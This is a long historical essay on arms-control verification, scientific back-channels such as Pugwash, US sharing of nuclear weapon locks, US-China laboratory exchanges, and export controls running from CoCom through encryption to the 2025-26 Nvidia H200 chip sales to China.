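Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him, but President Ronald Reagan was not interested. Two months later the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, suggested at a conference in Copenhagen that scientists should set up their own laboratory to detect tests, without waiting for their governments.

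Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had developed a similar plan, which he presented at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov obtained his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the NRDC. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Soviet test site, with permanent instruments in holes 100 metres deep to avoid surface noise. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later. The teams also set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock under each site carried seismic waves, information needed to determine the value of $a$.

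The Soviets had suspended testing, so the stations had no nuclear explosion to measure that summer. But their presence showed that Moscow would admit American scientists and equipment to a region it had kept secret, and that impressed the House of Representatives. In August it voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets refrained from testing. The Senate took another six years to force a halt. Von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in these events, acknowledge that the demonstration did not persuade Reagan, though his administration helped by quickly approving the export of the seismographs.

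### Each side measures the other's bomb

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it for sixteen years, chiefly because the two governments disagreed about how to measure a test. The Soviet Union wanted to use distant seismographs, while the United States wanted to put a cable into a shaft close to the one holding the weapon. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. Instruments measure how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the wave's speed and so the power of the explosion. This method is more direct, but it brings foreign technicians within metres of the other side's bomb.

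In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear device at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. Scientists from both countries measured each explosion by both the seismic and cable methods. The two sides could then use the known size of each explosion to correct the seismic formula for that site, and the experiment showed that seismic measurement worked. In 1990 the two countries ratified the treaty, with seismic monitoring for most purposes and cable measurement in certain cases.

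Conditions were ideal, since both governments had announced the explosions and wanted the measurements to succeed. The measurements were enough for a dispute about the size of tests at known sites, but they gave much less evidence about whether seismographs would detect a small test in a hidden cavern.

Gronlund credits von Hippel, Velikhov, Cochran and the physicist Roald Sagdeev with rescuing the treaty, and says they proposed the experiment. Yet von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran do not mention the experiment in their own long account of what they achieved in those years. By the time the experiment took place, Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed the INF Treaty and accepted inspectors at missile factories. The scientists had probably made the idea easier to accept, but two governments still as hostile as in 1983 would hardly have let each other's technicians near a live weapon.

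### Checking and the decision to agree

Several episodes suggest that the political decision to seek agreements came before the technical means of checking compliance were ready. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled the HEXAGON satellite to save money. The CIA's director appealed, using studies that showed the American proposals for SALT depended on the large-scale photographs HEXAGON would take. Nixon restored the satellite, partly because the government wanted to negotiate. In August 1986 the Politburo overruled Akhromeyev when Sandia's engineers were only beginning to work on specific designs to monitor a factory gate.

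People who doubted that compliance could be checked also tended to doubt the limits themselves. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs demanded verification by more than American intelligence alone, but they also demanded that any agreement preserve American superiority and leave them free to modernise, conditions that no Soviet government would have accepted. The CIA's reservations are harder to dismiss, since it knew what its satellites could miss. Gleason (2024) finds that verification was often blamed for stalling talks on space weapons when political and strategic disagreements had done more to stall them. Vaynman and Volpe instead trace the failure of the anti-satellite talks to spacecraft that looked alike.

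Good verification methods are not enough to produce agreements. In 1989 a Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector picked up radiation from warheads on the cruiser *Slava* from 70 metres away, although American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive checks. Around the same time, the physicist Steve Fetter showed how to estimate a reactor's lifetime plutonium production from traces in its graphite. An American laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has yet used it.

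Other evidence points the other way. In April 1964 Johnson, Khrushchev and the British prime minister announced parallel cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, without any inspection. The political will existed, at least in public, but ACDA doubted that the Soviets had kept their promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had the support of détente under two presidents and still stalled, largely over measurement.

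The terms of the agreements also closely matched what each side could check by methods it could tolerate. Nixon and Brezhnev limited silos because satellites could count them. Reagan and Gorbachev abolished missiles but not their warheads, although they were on better terms than any earlier pair of Cold War leaders. The decision to agree seems to best explain the timing of the agreements, and the available methods of checking explain how far they could go. The X-ray scanner affected both timing and scope, because by 1987 Moscow was ready to admit inspectors and Washington needed a way to monitor a Soviet factory that it would also accept at an American one.

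## Pugwash and other scientific contacts: testimony against the archives

The idea for the automatic seismic stations that American and Soviet diplomats haggled over in 1963 came from a conference of scientists in London the previous September, one of a series called Pugwash. Participants have since credited the series with the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Historians who have read the surviving papers are more cautious. Engineers who later visited each other's weapons laboratories have made similar claims, which are just as hard to check.

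### How Pugwash worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists issued a manifesto asking their colleagues to meet and discuss the dangers of the hydrogen bomb. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), a small committee chose whom to invite, and invited them as individuals, not as representatives of governments. The participants talked in private, then published a statement of findings and recommendations. By 1962 attendance had grown to 175.

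Participants spoke for themselves, but they were useful mainly because their governments listened to them. Soviet scientists came as an official delegation, and in 1971 one American political scientist doubted that Pugwash was non-governmental for that reason. Some American scientists kept in close touch with the White House because it gave them more standing with foreign colleagues (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). In the early 1960s, however, the State Department forbade members of the arms control agency's advisory board to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Government involvement made the talks less independent than the rules implied, but Soviet physicists without access to the Kremlin could have done little with their ideas.

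The arrangement also narrowed what people discussed. Japanese participants, like much of the Japanese public, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while in the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates increasingly took deterrence as their starting point.

Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025), a sympathetic account, reports that many people credit the conferences with laying the foundations of the test ban, the missile defence treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature for the Urban Institute in 2019. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in the treaties of 1963 and 1972. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev both acknowledged its work, though politicians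 have little to lose by praising scientists after the event.

Kraft and colleagues conclude only that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. Many of the relevant records are still secret, and informal talks leave few traces. The best-known scholarly case for Pugwash's influence is *Unarmed Forces* (1999) by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, which Kraft and colleagues do not set out to refute. Evangelista worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, so he did not rely on participants' memories alone. But a scientist's report in a ministry's files proves only that the idea reached the ministry. Showing that the government acted on it, and would have acted differently without it, requires more evidence.

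### The black boxes

American and Soviet scientists at the London conference of September 1962 tried to break the deadlock over inspections by jointly proposing that each country put sealed, automatic seismographs, called "black boxes", in its own earthquake zones. The host could not tamper with the instruments without breaking the seals, and an international body would examine them and their records. Readings taken nearby would identify more of the tremors as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to visit. The stations needed no crew, so Moscow would not have to let foreigners live at them.

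The Soviet government took up the proposal quickly. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three such stations and naming the towns near which they could stand. He would even let foreigners help deliver and collect the instruments, if Soviet officials could take precautions against spying. An American panel had already suggested unmanned stations in 1959, but the scientists in London added the support of Soviet scientists. The short interval between the conference and the letter makes it likely that this support helped.

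The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it needed neither stations nor inspections, and nobody installed a black box. American seismologists did not record near the Soviet test site until their private venture of 1986. The scientists had worked out a sensible way to check a comprehensive ban, but the governments chose the narrower ban that the West had first offered more than three years before the London conference. The treaty would probably have been the same if nobody had proposed the black boxes.

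Informal contact may also have done some harm, because one side can mistake the other's thinking aloud for an offer. Arthur Dean may not have been the only American to privately mention two or three inspections a year. By some accounts, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, discussed similar numbers with a Soviet scientist that autumn as an opening bid.

### An editor as go-between

A different kind of private contact more plausibly contributed to the 1963 treaty. Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, had campaigned against nuclear testing. He met Khrushchev in December 1962, partly on an errand for the Vatican, and again in April 1963 at Khrushchev's house on the Black Sea. At the second meeting he passed on Kennedy's assurance that the dispute over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. Khrushchev replied that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept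 three inspections, had then looked foolish when the Americans asked for eight, and could not go back to his colleagues again.

Cousins reported this to Kennedy and suggested that the president make a dramatic offer of peace before the Soviet party leadership met in June. His advice went to Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who drafted Kennedy's 10 June address at American University.

For years the main source for this was Cousins's own account, published in 1972. The historian Allen Pietrobon has since used archival records to argue, in *The Role of Norman Cousins and Track II Diplomacy* (2016), that Cousins deserves much more credit than historians had given him. Pietrobon's case is stronger than the one for the black boxes because it has fewer steps. Cousins spoke to both leaders and put his advice in writing, and a few weeks later Kennedy did something close to what he had advised.

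Without Cousins, Kennedy's speech might have come later or taken less account of Khrushchev's troubles at home, but the treaty would probably still have followed. Before the speech, Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed sending envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev had his own reasons to want an agreement that summer, including the quarrel with China.

### Turning Moscow against missile defences

Pugwash's admirers make their most interesting claim about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites, each with up to 100 interceptors, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site.

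American scientists had argued for years that missile defences, though they look harmless, drive an arms race. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack if 200 of its warheads would reach the enemy in retaliation, and it expects 250 to survive a first strike. If the enemy builds interceptors that might stop three warheads out of four, the country needs 800 survivors to be sure of landing 200. If the interceptors turn out to stop only one in four, 600 would land. So even a defence that nobody trusts can lead the other side to more than triple its force, leaving the defender worse off. Interceptors also work best against the few missiles left after a surprise attack, which makes striking first more tempting in a crisis.

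American scientists almost certainly put this argument to Soviet ones. Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented it in a paper at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. A smaller Soviet–American study group, first proposed at the 1960 Moscow conference, later took it up. Evangelista and colleagues recount that the Soviet participants resisted at first, because they thought a weapon that shot down missiles was plainly better than the missiles, and that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them.

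By the late 1960s several influential Soviet scientists agreed, but not all of them needed Pugwash to reach that view. Andrei Sakharov, who did not belong to the Pugwash group, designed weapons and could do the calculations himself. In July 1967 he wrote to the party leadership, urging it to accept an American proposal to hold back on missile defences.

The evidence that the Pugwash scientists then persuaded their own government is weaker. The head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences and knew senior officials. Evangelista found a report that Millionshchikov wrote in September 1972 on fifteen years of Pugwash, and considers it particularly valuable. But Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued state support, four months after the treaty, when he had reason to claim some credit for it.

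Soviet policy certainly changed. In June 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that the danger came from offensive weapons, not defensive ones. By the time the SALT talks opened in November 1969, Soviet negotiators were arguing that missile defences could speed up the race. But other things could explain the change. The system the Soviets were building around Moscow was expensive and would have stopped few missiles. In August 1969 the American Senate narrowly approved a defensive system called Safeguard, and Moscow had good reason to fear American technology in a race to build interceptors. In 1971 the Soviets pressed for a treaty on defences alone, which would have halted the part of the competition they were most likely to lose.

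Soviet leaders worried about cost and about Safeguard would probably have accepted some limit on missile defences even if their scientists had not gone to Udaipur. The scientists may have affected how far the limit went. Those worries could have led Moscow to seek a higher ceiling or a temporary pause, whereas the argument about deterrence is a reason to keep defences close to nothing permanently. That would be a real contribution, but it has to be inferred because the leaders left little record of their reasons.

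### Sharing locks with an enemy

Scientific contacts can also pass on technology. A country might well want its enemy to have permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because a mutinous officer or a thief could otherwise use one of the enemy's warheads against it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases and asks why the United States shared such safety technology with some rivals and not with others. The same question now arises over AI safety methods.

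| Recipient | Years | What Washington could offer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1962–63 | The idea of a PAL | Washington passed it on |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex locks | Washington withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Washington withheld them |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Washington shared them |

In the Soviet case a conversation was enough, because once the Soviets knew that warhead locks were possible and that the Americans thought them worth having, their own engineers could design them without any American seeing a Soviet warhead. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, even described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962.

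Later locks were built deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass them would disable it. Engineers cannot design such a lock without knowing the warhead in detail, and a written description leaves out much of what experienced engineers know, so the two sides have to work together for a long time while each protects its own designs. The recipient also has to worry, as Pakistani officials did, about a backdoor, a hidden feature that would let the Americans disable the weapon or learn something about it. Ding argues that long contact between engineers eases both problems because it passes on the unwritten knowledge and gives the recipient grounds for trust. American and Russian weapons scientists had that contact in the 1990s, and the others did not have enough of it.

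This explains well why the Soviet transfer of 1962–63 was easy, but the three later cases have other explanations too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear members to help any country acquire nuclear weapons if that country had not tested one before 1967, so American lawyers could object to almost any work on Pakistani warheads. After the Soviet collapse, the US government feared the theft of Russia's weapons so much that it paid for much of the cooperation, and Russia's laboratories badly needed the money. The contact between engineers may have been as much a result of this shared interest as a cause of the sharing. China is the better test because neither the treaty's ban nor these motives applied, and an American who ran the exchanges has described them.

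### Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons laboratories

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the contacts to Yang Fujia, a Chinese physicist who visited Los Alamos in 1978. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang was close to the weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to tour the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, which no Westerner had visited before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for his old colleagues, who needed to know how well the ground there carried seismic waves.

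He also took home a request for help with PALs. American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak, since China had tested a bomb in 1964 and the treaty counts it as a nuclear-weapon state. The request shows Chinese interest in American locks eight years before Ding's China case begins.

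Both sides used the visits to learn about each other. Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, came to Los Alamos in 1988. Of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in 1990, three worked on foreign intelligence analysis, and their hosts knew that only the other two were weapons scientists. In October 1994, Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, China's main weapons centre. His hosts talked freely but did not mention that China was testing a nuclear device that week.

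Hecker's laboratory concluded from the visits that China had designed its warheads to be reliable and relied on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive could set off a significant nuclear blast. The Chinese particularly wanted to work on warhead safety, but the State Department limited the official programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from half a dozen agencies supervised it. Civilian institutes on both sides joined, and the Americans lost the ties they had built with the Chinese weapons designers. The programme's high point was a week-long demonstration of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

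This fits Ding's argument in one respect, because the engineers who would have had to work together on locks never got far enough to try. But after more than a decade of visits, Washington's refusal to allow those contacts to cover warheads was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of contact.

The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in 1999, when a House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The committee relied partly on documents a Chinese informant gave the CIA in 1995. Newspapers pointed to Los Alamos, and the laboratory dismissed a scientist, Wen Ho Lee, who later pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information. Prosecutors never charged him with spying.

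A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the head of American intelligence, agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its later work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it urged the government to weigh the value of the laboratory contacts before giving them up. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos. But the stolen information was real, and officials could fear that the exchanges would lead to further losses even if they had not caused this one. Beijing broke off all contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years.

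In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the earlier cooperation. His superiors required a letter from Washington stating that it had been legal and had benefited both sides. The Cox committee's charges had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose relatives seemed to believe that they had copied their bombs. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial", and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme. Officials in two administrations favoured some cooperation with China, but none would state in writing that China had also benefited from it.

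Work with Chinese civilian institutes did recover. American laboratories helped secure radioactive material at eleven facilities before the 2008 Olympics. Hecker, by then at Stanford, ran workshops in Beijing on nuclear terrorism and North Korea until the pandemic interrupted them. He cites a 2020 assessment in which Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that semi-official nuclear dialogues of this kind had improved understanding but had not changed policy for long or reduced mistrust much.

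Hecker's search of Russian publications shows that Chinese and Russian weapons institutes also worked together from the early 1990s, mostly on the science behind weapons rather than their safety. A Chinese letter from 2020 describes the cooperation as ongoing. Los Alamos already suspected in 1994 that China might have obtained help with PALs from Russia.

Hecker defends a programme that he helped to create, and his claims about what it achieved are inconsistent. He admits that nobody is sure how far China's weapons sites adopted the better security practices of its civilian ones, but elsewhere he credits the cooperation with greatly improving security at all Chinese nuclear sites. Against the charge of theft, he maintains that the Chinese wanted to learn how Americans organised and ran a weapons laboratory more than they wanted particular secrets, and that they have since rebuilt their weapons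 academy on similar lines. A critic could reply that this knowledge was worth more to them than a warhead drawing. But most of the rebuilding took place after 1999, when the exchanges had stopped, and China could draw on published American research and on scientists trained at American universities. Ending the exchanges did not prevent the rebuilding, and it deprived the United States of one of its few views of the Chinese weapons programme.

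## Exceptions in export controls: what the rules let through and what followed

The officials who kept Los Alamos from discussing warhead locks with Chinese engineers were deciding about a single programme. With export controls, governments make such decisions for thousands of products at once, in rules that state numbers and conditions. The rules show fairly precisely which trade with a rival a government allowed and which it refused, and licence counts, sales figures and smugglers' prices give some idea of what happened next.

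### How a control works

An American company that wants to sell a dual-use product abroad first checks whether it appears on the Commerce Control List. In 2005 the list gave detailed specifications for about 2,400 items, including software and know-how (Congressional Research Service, 2005). If the product is listed, the exporter may need a licence, depending on where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a policy fixed in advance. Under that policy, BIS may judge each case on its merits or start from a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban. The law also requires officials to consider the destination country. The criteria in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) include the country's nuclear weapons capability and its record of keeping nuclear agreements.

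A government can make an exception in four ways. It can take an item off the control list, which is simple but makes the item available to everyone. It can control only versions above some level of performance, which works until the technology advances or a buyer connects enough weaker machines. It can treat one country better than another, but the favored country may resell the item. Or it can allow a purpose, such as oil exploration, but the buyer may find another use for the machine after delivery.

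### CoCom

Congress passed the Export Control Act of 1949 partly because trade in the 1930s had helped future enemies prepare for war, as the National Academies recounted in 1987. That November the United States and its allies finished setting up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which had fifteen members by 1953. It was not based on a treaty, had no power to punish anyone and probably never had a written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

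CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country applied through its own government for a one-time exception. Representatives met weekly to consider the requests, and a single objection could block a sale.

The value of exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, when CoCom approved 886 of them, averaging about $240,000 each. The United States had the longest and strictest control list of any member, yet American companies accounted for nearly half of the exceptions between 1971 and 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that this was because computers were among the most common items on the embargo list and American firms were often the preferred or only supplier.

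The members disagreed most openly about selling computers to China, as *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) shows from archives in several countries. In October 1968 the American delegation argued that no controlled computer should go to China, because computers could make warheads more efficient and missiles more accurate. Japan told Washington that it would not accept tighter controls. A month later Britain proposed lifting controls on computers that were not meant for weapons or space exploration. The British government was paying about half of private companies' research costs under one computer programme, and the industry needed customers.

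For a time China faced stricter licensing than the Soviet Union on 42 items. By March 1975 CoCom's members had removed 41 of them, leaving only the computer. The 1979 report dates the end of China's stricter treatment to 1957, but Gong's records show that CoCom brought it back at the end of the 1960s. The error suggests that even Congress's own analysts could learn little about a committee that published nothing.

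In the 1980s American export policy shifted from favoring the Soviet Union over China to favoring China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States stopped agreeing to most exceptions for Moscow. Congress later wrote that policy into law, citing the Korean airliner that the Soviets shot down in 1983, as *Title I-Amendments to Export Administration Act of 1979* records. For China, American officials set a "green line", a level of technology below which they approved sales almost automatically. In 1985 export controls covered about $80 billion of American sales abroad, and some 70% of that involved technology below the old green line, according to a speech in the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Export Policy and National Security*. Much of the paperwork therefore delayed sales to allies of goods that Washington considered safe to sell to China.

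The green line did not last either. After the Soviet Union broke up, Washington proposed giving the Soviet successor states better terms than China. A 1992 briefing note in the files of Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office attributed this to politics rather than strategy. The same computer was equally useful for designing warheads in 1969, 1985 and 1992, but American policy towards China had changed each time.

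The best-known breach of the controls bypassed the exceptions procedure. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Soviet shipyard with computer-guided machines for milling submarine propellers, after giving their governments false descriptions of the equipment. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Buyers could also turn to Sweden and Switzerland, which stayed outside CoCom, but both avoided sales that might cause a serious dispute with its members.

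The embargo cost the West little because the Soviet market was small. The Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China* uses this to explain why the same policy costs far more against China. The Jamestown Foundation, another conservative research institute, also doubts that the old methods will work as well again.

### Research that stays open

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel led by Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, recommended focusing export controls on the know-how for designing and making products more than on the products themselves. Officials then had to decide whether a lecture could count as an export. In August 1982 the Defense Department had about a hundred unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego.

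A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported the following month. It accepted that the Soviets had acquired a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it had come through open scientific communication. Far more had come through spies, legal purchases and resale through other countries. The panel wanted strict controls on a few narrow areas and no restrictions elsewhere.

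Some officials wanted to deny much more. A March 1985 letter in the CIA's files supports an effort to keep "sensitive scientific and technical information" from the Soviet Union, although the information was available through the government's public clearinghouse for research reports.

President Reagan decided mostly in the scientists' favour that September, in directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development and production. Results of fundamental research would stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1985), and the government would use classification where it needed control. The exemption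 therefore depends on whether such results are ordinarily shared, not on their subject. A university can publish a paper on a laser, while a company may need a licence to send a foreign factory its unpublished method for making the same laser.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was warier and found a loophole in the directive and the memorandum that went to the Cabinet with it. Officials could still impose restrictions provided for by statute, including those in the export control law.

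Nobody can measure how much harm the exemption has done, since a reader in Moscow or Beijing needs no licence and leaves no record. The Corson panel's finding is good evidence that the harm was small in 1982. But the finding concerned the Soviet Union, whose factories were slow to use what its scientists read, and Chinese industry is much quicker. Later administrations nevertheless reaffirmed the directive. American universities benefited from the directive whatever the Soviets did, so it never depended on relations with Moscow the way the green line depended on relations with Beijing.

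### Encryption

Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, like a missile part. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI wanted to keep that rule. Software companies wanted to sell one secure product worldwide, and cryptographers argued that computer code was a form of speech.

The first limit was based on performance. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export encryption software with 40-bit secret keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number, so trying every value of a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

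President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover keys. In July 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The 56-bit limit had seemed generous at the start of the decade, but American companies could now export only products that a small organisation could break.

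Foreign competition helped end most of the remaining controls on encryption. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign buyers who wanted long keys could get them elsewhere, so American companies lost sales. That May a federal appeals court found that the controls on source code violated the right to free speech, though the ruling never became final. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review, but it kept the ban for a few states, including Iran and North Korea.

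Intelligence agencies have published little about what they lost, so the case for denial is hard to judge. The old limit also left a security flaw. Programmers had never removed the weak export keys of the 1990s, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to use them.

### How the H200 became the ceiling

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia, the leading maker, designed weaker chips to comply with each new limit. US policy on one of these chips, the H20, changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

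On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The announcement followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that fell below two technical limits. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. The second limit was 6,500 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory.

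Exporters also had to show that:

- their shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of their sales of it to users in the United States;
- the sales would not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for American customers;
- an independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment;
- the Chinese buyer would screen its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely.

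Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, so chips bound for China had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government took its share as an import tariff.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed unrestricted sales in the language of "us or them". He said in January that the outcome of the AI race directly affects whether America or China is militarily stronger, and that the matter "is that black and white" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary because he feared giving China "potentially millions of chips" generations beyond what it could make (Moolenaar 2025).

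Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales in a bureau press release, saying they "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia's chips and software will have less reason to build competing products. Later in the year, Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people who spoke to The Information.

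Even Mast's bill would not ban AI chip exports. It would give Congress a say over them and write the H200 rule's security conditions into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The committee passed it 42 to 2 (Roll Call, 2026), although the White House adviser David Sacks opposed it. So by early 2026 both camps accepted some sales and mainly disagreed about how many to allow and who should decide.

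### Two governments, two licences

Exporters asked to send 3.4 million of the chips to Chinese companies, and BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which draws on records that Mast's committee released in November. To ship all the approved chips under the 50% rule, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to sell about 1.76 million of the same chips in the United States. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list only after they had their licences.

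The Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 sales. In January, Sacks complained that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, and Beijing required the companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

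By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models, and wanted companies to run the finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

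Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even at $20,000 each, which is probably too low, $2.4 billion would pay for only 120,000 chips. So either most of the stock in Hong Kong was unsold or had been sold earlier, or the stock was smaller than the two people believed.

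Chinese companies spent far more on chips below the control threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that American rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

Prices in the unofficial market are the best evidence of leakage. At the end of October, a dealer quoted more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Dealers would not quote such prices for servers they could not supply, so some chips are getting past the ban, but at these prices a buyer cannot easily get hundreds of thousands of them. Chinese chips did not yet match the H200, although they were taking over much of the market that Nvidia had lost.

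### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on one in Malaysia or Singapore. An export rule based on where the chip is shipped does not cover this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026, the same day Mast's committee released its records. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments.

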